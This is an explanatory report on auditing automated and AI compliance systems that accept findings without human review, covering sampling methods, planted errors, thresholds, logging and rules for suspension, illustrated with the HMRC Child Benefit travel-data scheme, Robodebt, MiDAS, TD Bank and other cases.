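Planting errors works only if they resemble the AI's own mistakes. Beck and colleagues' workers caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of errors that required the rules, so an organisation that planted only misspelt figures would have missed this weakness. The best errors to plant are probably ones the AI has made before, including violations that it marked as compliant. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) put 36 errors into an AI-written research paper and asked reviewers to record where each error was and why it was wrong. This prevents a reviewer from getting credit for rejecting a finding for the wrong reason.

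Staff should know that the organisation plants errors, but not which findings contain them, and someone has to remove every planted finding before anyone acts on it. If a queue of 1,000 findings already contains ten errors, adding 20 more raises the share of wrong findings from 1% to about 3%, which may itself keep reviewers more alert. The planting also has to continue, because if it stops, the catch rate could fall and the organisation would no longer have a way to notice.

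## How automatically accepted findings are checked afterwards

Planted errors show what reviewers miss, but reviewers never see the findings that the organisation accepts automatically. Unless someone checks a sample of those findings, the organisation can't know how many are wrong. It will also retrain its AI on an incomplete record, which can make the AI worse at the kinds of findings nobody checks.

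### Why reviewing only the flagged findings leaves a blind spot

An AI that misses many cases can still look accurate to people who check only what it flags. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) had a small language model label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs but wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs, so a check of only the flagged postings would have found few mistakes.

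The misses also followed a pattern. The model caught remote jobs when a short posting mentioned remote work at the top, but missed them when a long posting mentioned it once. Long postings tend to be for better-paid jobs, so the remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught. A compliance model might similarly miss a violation buried in a long negotiated contract, and these contracts often have the most at stake.

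Retraining on reviewed cases can make the system miss more errors in the cases nobody reviews. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a simple model in which software sends a police officer to one of two areas each day and learns only from the crimes the officer finds. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the software ends up sending the officer to the 11% area every time. Learning from crimes that residents report as well weakens this effect but doesn't remove it, and customer complaints would probably help a compliance team in the same limited way. *Beyond Ads* (2021) raises the same concern about pollution inspections, where an algorithm could keep choosing the same facilities while a worse polluter goes unvisited.

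Lenders have a related problem, because they learn whether a customer repays only if they grant the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a model retrained only on the loans it approved can end up as far from the right model as its settings allow, even if the customers never change. This is a worst case, and ordinary retraining may do much less damage. But a lender that measures performance only on approved loans won't see the damage, because that measure is also misleading (*Fighting Sampling Bias*, 2024).

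The remedy is to check some of the cases the AI dismissed. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) recommends doing this at a known rate that doesn't depend on the AI's own scores. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) explains that the US tax authority has long audited a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how common non-compliance is, and separately targeted suspicious returns to collect tax. Reviewers can recheck most compliance findings without involving anyone outside the organisation, for example by rereading a contract already on file, so critics' objection that random audits burden honest taxpayers matters less here.

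### What a random sample can prove

The upper bound used to choose a threshold also applies to a random sample of accepted findings. If a sample of *n* findings contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 3/*n*. With an error rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 cases.

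The table applies the rule at the review cost of 30 currency units used earlier.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 30 | 900 |
| 1% | 300 | 9,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 90,000 |
| 1 in 23,000 | 70,000 | 2,100,000 |

The first two rows match the caps suggested earlier for low and medium findings, and both are practical to check. The last row is the rate of harmful under-ranked critical findings at which reviewing the whole accepted tier would break even. The invented organisation accepts 9,000 findings a month on rank alone, so checking for that rate would mean reviewing every one of them for more than seven months. This would undo the saving from automatic acceptance, and the organisation would probably have changed its model before the check was finished.

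A smaller sample might still find a critical error. If five of the 9,000 findings accepted automatically each month contain critical errors, a random sample of 300 has about a 16% chance of including at least one of them. On average, the organisation would take about six months to find the first, and by then it would have accepted about 30.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, similarly concludes that safety tests of AI models are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare ones. For example, 520 tests that find no harm barely help to tell a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the tests should still give the higher one a 44% chance.

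Even the practical limits need more checks if the sample contains an error. One error in 300 checks raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and supporting a limit of 1% with one error takes about 475 checks. The rule also assumes that the people checking the sample recognise every error. If they catch only 70%, 300 checks that find no errors support a limit of 1.4%, and a limit of 1% takes about 430 such checks. The errors must be roughly independent, as they must for the threshold.

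### Finding critical errors without checking everything

Random sampling can therefore verify the limits for minor errors but rarely those for critical ones. An organisation can do better by sampling more heavily where an error would do the most harm. Suppose that 500 of the 9,000 accepted findings concern subjects such as sanctions or customer data, where a mistake could be critical. Auditors check half of these and one in 50 of the other 8,500, for a total of 420 checks:

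| Group | Findings | Checked | Wrong | Each error counts as | Estimated errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive subjects | 500 | 250 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Everything else | 8,500 | 170 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

The auditors found 11 errors in 420 checks, but this rate of 2.6% is too high for the findings as a whole because they deliberately favored findings they thought were more likely to be wrong. To correct for this, they count each error as 1 divided by the chance of picking that finding, then add up the results. This gives an estimate of 70 errors in 9,000 findings, or about 0.8%.

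If all five under-ranked critical findings are in the sensitive group, this sample has a 97% chance of including at least one, compared with 21% for a simple random sample of 420. The groups should be based on the requirement rather than the AI's severity rank, because a wrong rank put these findings in the accepted tier.

The estimate for the larger group is very uncertain because it rests on one error that counts as 50. The true number of errors could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 275. Farahat had the same problem, since a single reading sometimes represented 300 job postings. The correction only works if every accepted finding has some chance of being selected, however harmless it looks.

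Auditors can also concentrate on cases that resemble past failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on many variants of the same maths problems. In one problem, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures occurred when an area was 35, apparently because the model kept getting 35 × 43 wrong. By testing such inputs more often and reweighting the results, the researchers needed up to 156 times fewer runs to estimate the failure rate. For another model and problem, they needed between 4 and 16 times fewer. A compliance team would probably gain less, because the researchers could generate new variants and check the answers automatically, which nobody can do with real contracts.

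Reviewers can also search for repeats of a known critical error. If the AI once accepted a promise to report a data breach "promptly" when the rule required 72 hours, software can search every accepted contract for breach clauses that don't mention a number of hours. The search can't estimate an error rate, but it covers all the findings instead of a sample of a few hundred.

Synthetic critical cases are probably the most efficient test of the ranking. They test the AI, unlike the planted errors described earlier, which test reviewers. The organisation writes contracts or transactions that contain a critical violation, mixes them into the AI's normal input, and counts how many end up in the accepted tier. In the pessimistic version of the invented example, the AI had to send at least 99.6% of critical findings to people. About 750 varied synthetic cases with no failures would support that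 figure. Random checking would take 70,000 findings, because almost none of them would be critical. Nobody has to review the synthetic results, since the right answers are known in advance. However, the 99.6% would apply only to violations like the ones the organisation thought of.

A second system can check all the accepted findings and send the disagreements to a person. It should work differently from the first, because similar models can make the same mistakes. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tested ways to check translations of mathematical statements into computer code. A numerical check flagged 41 statements that a published data set listed as correct, and all 41 were defective. An LLM that compared the meaning of the two versions had missed many of the defects that the numerical check found. In another collection, eight of the 12 statements flagged by the numerical check were defective.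 For compliance, the second system might be a simple program that searches for dates and amounts or looks up names in a sanctions list. The next best choice is a model from another company. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a study of AI reviewers of scientific papers, suggests that two different models may do better together than either does alone.

### How lawyers test the documents they discard

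During discovery in American lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents that the other has requested and is entitled to see. There can be millions of files, so lawyers use AI to sort them and may never read those it marks as irrelevant. An *elusion test* estimates how many of the documents marked irrelevant are actually relevant. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, a trade body for discovery specialists, describes this test as increasingly the industry's preferred check.

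Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, set out a procedure that would also suit accepted compliance findings:

1. Before the review, write down the target, the sample size, who will check the sample and what result will require further work.
2. Draw a random sample of the discarded documents.
3. Have qualified people judge each document without seeing the AI's answer.
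4. Show them the AI's answer where they disagree with it, let them reconsider, and log every change.
5. Calculate the share of discarded documents that are relevant, with a confidence interval, and use it to estimate how many of all the relevant documents the AI found.
6. If the result misses the target, correct the cause and test again.

Bias can affect step 3. ACEDS warns that people become biased if they know that every document in the sample was originally judged irrelevant. Mixing in some documents that the AI marked as relevant avoids this. Other information on the screen may also affect judgements. In Farahat's study, one person's judgements of whether a job was remote followed the salary about three times as closely when the salary was visible, though the evidence for this difference was inconclusive.

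Step 5 prevents the most common misunderstanding, which is to assume that a low error rate among accepted findings means few violations were missed. In one of Ahmadia and colleagues' examples, lawyers check 1,500 of 491,500 discarded documents and find ten relevant ones. That is only 0.67%, but at that rate the AI missed about 3,290 of roughly 10,000 relevant documents. It therefore found about 67% of them, though the true figure could be anywhere from 41% to 83%. A compliance team that reported "99.3% of accepted findings are correct" could likewise be missing a third of all violations.

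Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, which sells software for this kind of review. They advise lawyers not to commit too firmly to a numerical target, because the two sides may later agree that further improvement isn't worth the cost. That makes sense in a lawsuit, where the opponent can object. But a bank's compliance team should treat its limit as binding, because customers aren't present to object when the team decides that the error rate is good enough.

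### How banks test just below the alert threshold

Banks use a narrower test for suspicious payments. Monitoring software raises an alert when a transaction passes a threshold, and nobody investigates those that fall just short. In below-threshold testing, the bank takes a sample of these near misses and investigates them as if they had raised alerts. If many prove suspicious, the bank lowers the threshold and tests again. HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024) lists this among the methods Hong Kong banks commonly use, along with the reverse test, which examines alerts just above the threshold. If almost none of those are suspicious, the threshold may be too low.

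U.S. Bank's experience shows that the test works and how a bank can ignore it. According to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, the bank capped the number of alerts its software raised, largely to avoid hiring more investigators. Staff then sampled the alerts just below the caps. In November 2011, they concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed this way over the previous year had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to investigate more alerts, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012.

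When the bank later reviewed part of the period, it filed more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth more than $700 million. The caps and other limits on alerts accounted for 1,528 of these reports. FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty, which also covered other failures.

The sample came from the most suspicious part of what fell below the caps, so the 50% doesn't mean that half of all of it was suspicious. A compliance team that uses confidence scores would test the accepted findings closest to its threshold, such as those scoring 0.95 to 0.97 when the threshold is 0.95. This is a good way to find out whether the threshold is slightly too low. It won't reveal errors that the AI made with 99% confidence, so the team also needs the random sample.

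### What to log and what to watch

None of these checks works without good records. For every accepted finding, the log should contain:

- the document, the requirement, the verdict, the severity rank and the confidence score
- the versions of the model, its instructions and the rule, and the threshold in force
- whether auditors sampled the finding, their chance of picking it, and what they decided

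Auditors need each finding's chance of selection to reweight their results, and the version numbers to trace other findings with the same fault. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, expects organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance in *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit. It also expects them to log when and why reviewers override the AI, and to report test results to senior management.

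According to Ahmadia and colleagues, a new model, new instructions or a substantially different set of documents should prompt a new test immediately. The HKMA found that some banks also review their monitoring systems after a surge in alerts, a change in products or the appearance of a new type of crime. These banks' scheduled reviews took place every 12 to 24 months, which is too infrequent for an LLM whose supplier may update it several times a year.

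Other changes are only warnings. If the share of "compliant" verdicts rises from 80% to 90% in a month, suppliers may have improved their contracts or the AI may have become more lenient. To tell these apart, the team can run a weekly test on a fixed set of a few hundred documents with known answers. If the verdicts on the fixed set change, the cause is the model or its instructions. If they don't, the incoming documents have probably changed, and the team should sample more of them. Steady figures aren't proof of safety, so the random sample has to continue.

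### When to suspend automatic acceptance

U.S. Bank had the evidence but no rule that required it to act. An organisation should therefore decide in advance which result will suspend automatic acceptance. With a 1% error limit and a monthly sample of 300 medium findings, it might suspend the tier if the sample contains four or more errors. The table shows how often this would happen.

| True error rate | Chance of suspension in a given month |
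| --- | --- |
| 0.3% | 1% |
| 1% | 35% |
| 2% | 85% |
| 3% | 98% |

A tier well within its error limit would rarely be suspended by chance, while one with twice the permitted error rate would usually be suspended within a month. A stricter rule would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms. A single critical error should be enough to suspend automatic acceptance for the requirement concerned.

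The ICO's toolkit suggests manual review when automated processing falls outside its tolerance, but as an option rather than a firm expectation. It also suggests agreeing on a fallback method and how long to use it while developers fix the AI. The organisation has to plan for the extra work. With the 0.95 threshold from earlier, suspending the medium tier would send another 2,250 findings a month to people. At 20 minutes each, that is 750 hours, or about five more reviewers. An organisation without a plan for finding them will be tempted to stop testing, as U.S. Bank did.

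### How to reopen past findings

Suspension protects only future findings, so the organisation must also go back to those already accepted. The ICO expects organisations to have a process for reviewing and overturning past decisions. How many findings to reopen depends on the cause. If the AI misread one rule after an update, the team can use the log to find every verdict on that rule since the update. If nobody knows the cause, the team should reopen the findings accepted since the last sample that passed. U.S. Bank had limited its alerts since at least 2009, but its look-back focused largely on six-month periods, so the total number of reports it failed to file is unknown.

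It makes sense to start with findings where a correction can still prevent harm, such as those about an unsigned contract or a payment the bank can still stop. The most severe of the rest come next. If there are too many findings to reopen, the team can sample them first, then recheck every finding in the groups where it finds errors.

Before automatic acceptance resumes, the corrected system has to pass a new test. Ahmadia and colleagues warn against assuming that a fix worked, and against testing an AI on the examples used to train or adjust it. The team should therefore draw a fresh sample rather than reuse the findings that revealed the fault.

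## What happens when serious risks are ranked too low

A new test can show that a system no longer makes a certain mistake, but not that the organisation judged the mistake's potential harm correctly. Several public bodies and one large bank badly underestimated this kind of harm. They treated a type of error as minor, or a type of activity as not worth watching, and ran a system on that basis for months or years.

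Most of these systems were not AI. Britain's tax authority matched two databases, the Australian and Michigan systems applied fixed rules, and TD Bank's software looked for patterns that people had specified, so their error rates don't show how often a language model is wrong. But an organisation that accepts AI findings automatically has to make the same decisions about which checks to keep, whose losses to count and how fast to expand. Public bodies probably account for most of the known cases because auditors, ombudsmen and courts publish what they find, while a company can often settle its mistakes in private.

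### Child benefit and the missing return flights

His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. With a few exceptions, parents have to live in the UK to receive it, but they may have no contact with HMRC between a child's birth and 16th birthday. Parents who emigrated without telling HMRC could therefore keep receiving it for years. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find these parents using airline passenger data from the Home Office, the interior ministry.

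The compliance finding in this scheme was that a parent had left the country and not come back. The Home Office warned HMRC that Home Office data alone could not establish this. Airlines send passengers' details before departure, so the records include people who missed or cancelled their flight. The scheme also used only flight data at first, so a parent who flew out and came home by ferry appeared to have emigrated.

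HMRC ran a pilot from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office matched 4,262 of them to an absence of at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then searched Pay As You Earn (PAYE) payroll tax records and dropped a case if the parent seemed to have kept a job in Britain. HMRC opened enquiries into 3,656 of the rest, immediately suspended their payments and asked for proof of residence. It concluded that 61% of these claimants were ineligible.

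Three things had changed by the time the full rollout began in August 2025. First, the experienced staff were not available in time, and HMRC thought the payroll check was too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them, so a workshop of operational and policy staff moved the check to the end of the enquiry, after payments had stopped. Second, the workshop approved a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area, and HMRC did not test it. Third, the Home Office accidentally searched five years of travel instead of 12 months. HMRC didn't notice until the rollout was under way, because the share of claimants with a match was about the same as before.

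These were the results as of April 2026:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches that HMRC investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Payroll check showed a UK job | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

None of the 527 parents with a UK job lost a payment during the pilot, but all 5,327 such parents in the rollout did, because HMRC restored a simpler version of the check only after the complaints began.

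John-Paul Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, gave later figures in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee. By 27 July 2026, HMRC had found about 14,400 of the families eligible and 9,300 (39%) ineligible, with about 100 cases still open. It had therefore stopped payments to about three eligible families for every two ineligible ones. The true share of ineligible families may be slightly higher, because HMRC eventually let parents confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and some who had emigrated may have been wrongly found eligible.

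### "Remote" and "tolerable"

*HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*, published by the Northern Ireland news site The Detail, reports that officials had considered the risk that travel data would wrongly flag families and rated it "remote" and "tolerable". They rated the severity of the harm as "minimal". The article covers HMRC's data protection impact assessment, which was released under freedom of information law.

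The National Audit Office doesn't repeat these ratings, so their exact wording comes from The Detail's account of the documents. But the NAO's findings make the reported "tolerable" rating credible. In a separate equality assessment, HMRC expected only a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible families, and its internal auditors later found that nobody had formally assessed the risk of moving the payroll check.

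Whether the risk was remote depends on which group is counted. In the equality assessment, HMRC correctly expected the scheme to affect less than 1% of Child Benefit recipients, as 14,400 is about 0.2% of 6.9 million. But among the families the system flagged, about 60% were flagged wrongly, compared with 46% in the pilot. An organisation can make almost any error rate look tolerable by including enough people the system never flagged.

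The "minimal" rating is harder to defend. The benefit is £27.05 a week for a first child, and families who wrongly lost it also had to prove that they lived in the UK. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother who flew to Italy and came home through Dublin, crossing a land border that has no passport checks. HMRC asked her for three months of bank statements, a letter from her child's school and hospital records. Another woman lost her payments because she had missed a flight while in intensive care with sepsis.

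Of the 826 families in Northern Ireland whose payments HMRC suspended, 744 (90%) were eligible. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Jonathan Athow, a director general at HMRC, said that the pilot had probably covered only about 140 cases there, perhaps too few for the problem to show. This is not very convincing, because if the flags had been equally bad in the pilot, about 126 of the 140 would have been wrong, and even 20 would have stood out to anyone looking at Northern Ireland separately. The payroll check probably hid some of these errors, but a more likely explanation is that nobody broke the results down by region. Advice NI, which HMRC helps to fund, told The Detail that it would have warned HMRC about the border if anyone had asked.

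### A slow start that came too early to help

HMRC began cautiously, opening 200 to 400 new enquiries in most weeks of August and early September. But a slow start protects people only if the organisation waits to find out what happened to the first cases, and HMRC sped up before it had those results. By the week of 8 September, it had opened about 2,000 enquiries and closed only about 250. It opened 1,438 more the following week and 5,240 in the week of 20 October.

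The managers tracked ineligible claims and prevented losses but had no direct measure of how claimants were faring. The best warning came from phone calls. Weekly calls rose from 4% of open enquiries in mid-September to 13% by the end of the month. HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, as press reports began to appear. It nevertheless opened about 9,800 enquiries, some 40% of the total, in the two weeks from 13 October. It had set no threshold for suspending the scheme automatically. The data protection assessment had promised that weekly meetings would make it possible to spot problems quickly and halt the scheme, but The Detail says nothing changed until it and the Guardian reported on the families.

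The missing payroll check, which has received much of the blame, explains only part of the harm. Doing the check first would have spared at most about 5,300 families, and some 9,000 eligible families would still have lost their payments. In the pilot, which included the check, 39% of the families whose payments HMRC suspended were eligible. The bigger mistake was suspending payments because of a flag before asking the family. HMRC told the National Audit Office that immediate suspension was its usual approach in similar small-scale exercises, and it kept the practice for this larger one.

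Asking families first would have cost little compared with the £60 million that HMRC estimates the first rollout saved. At current rates, a month's benefit is about £117 for one child and £195 for two, so paying 9,300 ineligible families for an extra month would have cost between £1.1 million and £1.8 million if each had one or two children and HMRC recovered nothing.

### The relaunch

When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it gave parents a month to reply before suspending payments. Staff now check payroll records first, and the Home Office data includes sea and rail journeys. HMRC leaves out parents in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and it asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four. At first it opened only 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled every case.

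By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. In almost half of the closed enquiries, the family was ineligible. Marks compares this with 39% in the first rollout, but that figure would also have been about half without the 5,327 families that the payroll check cleared. There is no sign yet that the other changes have made the flags more accurate, although they have made a wrong flag much less harmful.

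It is also too early to judge the results, because families who still live in Britain tend to reply first. In December 2025, only 8% of the closed cases from the first rollout were ineligible. Marks told the Treasury Committee in January that HMRC had confirmed 71% of all the families as eligible and just under 5% as non-compliant, though he expected the non-compliant share to settle between 30% and 50%. HMRC later found recording errors in its early data, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). An organisation that stopped or expanded a system based on the first few hundred results could easily make the wrong decision.

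### One assumption and 433,000 people

Robodebt, which Australia's welfare agencies ran from 2015 to 2019, did far more damage with a simpler rule. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office had a figure for the whole year. If the two seemed to disagree and the person didn't supply payslips, the software spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

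Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other six, correctly reporting no income. Averaged over the year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady incomes, and people who move in and out of work are among the most likely to need benefits.

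Before Robodebt, staff examined such discrepancies themselves and could ask employers for records. Robodebt left it to the person to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes the 2023 finding of Australia's Royal Commission into the scheme that removing "the human element" was a key factor in the harm. Officials had also received legal advice in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was not a proper basis for a debt.

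The Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from roughly 433,000 people. Some of them may have owed money, but the averages couldn't show how much. People complained publicly from late 2016, yet averaging continued until the government conceded a court case in November 2019.

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), introduced in October 2013. The software sometimes spread a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks. When it found a discrepancy in someone's claim, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If no answer came in time, it could issue a finding of fraud. The penalty for fraud was four times the overpayment, and the state could collect it from wages and tax refunds.

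Lawsuits and a critical report by the state's auditor general forced a review of the fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The agency announced these results in 2017:

| How MiDAS reached the fraud finding | Findings | Share that was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Cases with human involvement had about half the error rate of those without it, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not a reliable measure of how many errors staff caught. Someone who wasn't guilty of fraud might still have received too much money by mistake. In 2022, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

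MiDAS also shows how a finding can become more serious without anyone noticing. A mismatch between two numbers is a low-severity finding that staff can settle with a telephone call, but when a letter went unanswered, the software turned the mismatch into a critical finding that the person had lied to get money. Silence was better evidence in HMRC's scheme, where many of the parents who didn't reply really had left. But silence is evidence only if the letter probably arrived, so the agency needs to try another way to reach the person before treating it as an answer. HMRC did this with follow-up calls and texts when it relaunched the scheme.

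### When the law changed and the software did not

Australia's agencies failed again after Robodebt, even though a person took part in every decision. The Targeted Compliance Framework requires people on income support to do things such as apply for jobs and attend appointments. If someone repeatedly failed to do so, a staff member considered whether they had a reasonable excuse. If they did not, the staff member recorded the failure and the computer cancelled the payment.

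This was how the law worked until April 2022, when Parliament changed a "must" to a "may". From then on, staff also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in the person's circumstances. The official explanation gave the example of someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up in the afternoon. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found that neither the software nor the staff ever checked whether cancellation was appropriate. Between April 2022 and July 2024, the system unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people.

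Some of the people might have lost their payments after a proper decision too, so these 964 results can't all be counted as wrong. Nobody can tell how many would have, because nobody made that decision. For those who would have kept their payments, the loss was serious. The usual payment was about A$715 to A$837 a fortnight, already below the A$978 that researchers consider the poverty line for a single adult. The Commonwealth Ombudsman calls the likely effect "profound, if not catastrophic" in the press release *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025).

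The error arose from ordinary misunderstandings. The employment department's policy team assumed that its lawyers knew how the software worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the new wording. Officials believed that the amendment only described what staff already did, so they changed nothing. Quality checks by both agencies also missed the error. A check that compares decisions only with the software's specification will pass all of them even when the specification is out of date.

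The department also had difficulty stopping the system. It paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024, but the system automatically cancelled another 45 people's payments under a different section of the same law. The department didn't pause those cancellations until 24 September, and told the Ombudsman about the problem in December.

An AI system can fail in the same way if the law or the company's policy changes after someone writes a rule into its instructions. The AI would apply the old rule accurately and with high confidence. An organisation therefore needs a named person to check every automated rule against its source whenever the source changes. It should also make sure that reviewers are deciding what the current rule requires, because carefully judging whether an excuse is reasonable can't make up for a required decision that nobody makes.

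### The transactions TD Bank never examined

The cases so far are about false alarms, but TD Bank missed violations, which helped criminals. In October 2024, the bank's American arm pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to breaking anti-money-laundering rules, and it agreed to pay about $3.1 billion in penalties to US authorities.

According to the US Department of Justice, the bank's automated monitoring excluded all domestic electronic transfers between bank accounts, most cheques and many other transaction types. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored. From 2014 to 2022, the bank added no monitoring scenarios and made no substantive changes to the existing ones, although it knew of gaps. Its executives kept the compliance budget flat, a policy staff called the "flat cost paradigm".

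Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts between 2019 and 2023. One network's leader moved about $470 million, much of it in cash over the counter, and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. Some staff noticed the activity, and some helped the networks. Criminal investigations eventually exposed the bank's failures.

A bank can have good reasons to exclude some transactions, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts. But exclusion is dangerous because it permanently treats transactions as compliant, without ranking their severity and without anyone seeing it. U.S. Bank had a sample and ignored it, but none of the audits described earlier would have sampled excluded transactions at all. A sample of closed alerts contains only transactions that raised an alert, and a test just below the threshold covers only transactions that the software scored.

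The remedy is mostly record-keeping. Every month, the organisation should check that the number of items it received equals the number it checked plus the number it excluded, and record a reason and an owner for each exclusion. Auditors should sample the excluded items as well as the accepted findings. In a contract review, the excluded items might be scanned pages that the AI couldn't read, annexes in another language or contracts from a subsidiary that nobody connected to the system.

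### A crisp packet and a cancelled alert

There are fewer well-documented cases in which an AI system produced the wrong finding, partly because people use the term "AI" loosely. OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025) lists HMRC's scheme as an AI incident on the grounds that the system automatically tracks and flags people. The National Audit Office describes the scheme as data matching, and HMRC says its staff made every decision to suspend a payment. On that evidence, calling the scheme AI is misleading.

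A clearer case occurred in October 2025 at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, which used AI to look for guns in its camera footage. As the BBC and others reported, the software mistook a 16-year-old boy's crisp packet for a gun, and armed police handcuffed and searched him. The district's safety team had already reviewed the images and cancelled the alert, but the principal hadn't seen the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer.

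This finding had the right severity, since a gun in a school is critical, and the person who checked it got the answer right. The check failed because it didn't control what happened next. HMRC had a similar problem because its staff examined the evidence only after the payment had stopped. When a wrong finding can hurt someone within minutes, the organisation has to decide whether to wait for the review before acting. For a possible gun, it may well decide not to wait, but then a cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert.

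### Who rates the harm and who bears it

In each of the public schemes, the people who rated the harm would not suffer it themselves. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* quotes the Ombudsman's view that the Australian department appeared "to pass the risk" of cancellation decisions to job seekers. The officials probably weren't callous. HMRC's team had a target for fraud but none for mistakes, and it designed the letters without involving HMRC's own customer service specialists.

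The organisation may also misread its own evidence afterwards. HMRC told the National Audit Office that complaints and compensation had stayed low. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200, which averages about 22 pence across the 14,400 eligible families. This is weak evidence that families came to little harm, because they could get compensation only if they showed financial loss or distress, and many had just spent weeks proving where they lived.

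The duration of an error matters as much as its size, but severity ranks often leave it out. Losing £27 for one week is a nuisance for a family, but losing it every week for three months may cause them to miss bills. HMRC completed 76% of its enquiries into eligible families by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, but it couldn't say how long it took on average to restore a payment. Before automating a type of finding, an organisation should estimate how long a mistake would last and what the person would have to do to correct it. A finding isn't low severity if a mistake would take three months and a 14-page form to correct, even if the sum is small.

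People outside the organisation can often supply this estimate. An advice group knows which documents its clients can't get, and a supplier knows what it would lose from a wrong "non-compliant" finding. One conversation with Advice NI before the pilot would probably have prevented the worst errors in Northern Ireland.

### Manual checks fail too, and the savings were real

HMRC's defenders have a reasonable case, though the accuracy of the first rollout supports it only weakly. In that rollout, 39% of the people investigated were ineligible, compared with about 50% in HMRC's other Child Benefit investigations and about 40% in its older tax credit investigations. Matching the tax credit work is a weak defence because that work led to a scandal in which Concentrix, a company that checked claims for HMRC, wrongly stopped the tax credits of thousands of people. HMRC ended the contract in 2016.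 HMRC thought the realistic alternative to travel data was to ask all claimants to reconfirm their eligibility regularly, which would bother millions of people to find the same few thousand.

Error and fraud in Child Benefit also cost HMRC an estimated £270 million in 2025-26, about 2% of what it paid out. Gareth Davies, head of the National Audit Office, says in the press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* that HMRC is right to look for new methods and shouldn't let this experience discourage it. The press release also says that "over 8000" eligible claimants lost payments without warning. This figure apparently leaves out the 5,327 whom the payroll check later cleared, so it understates the number of families affected.

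The savings are less certain than they look. HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year and now estimates £60 million from the first rollout. That is about £6,500 for each ineligible family, or more than four years of benefit for one child, so the estimate presumably includes future payments that these families would otherwise have received. HMRC still has to work out the cost of correcting its mistakes, including more than 22,500 telephone calls. It had projected savings of £366 million over five years, but Marks now expects less than £350 million.

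Even at £60 million, the scheme probably saved far more than it cost. That justifies using travel data, but it doesn't justify dropping the payroll check or suspending payments without notice. The savings came from families who had left the country, and HMRC could have found nearly all of them with the check in place and a month's notice. In a fair comparison with the same scheme run with both safeguards, HMRC gained perhaps £2 million and a faster start by leaving them out, while 14,400 eligible families lost their payments.

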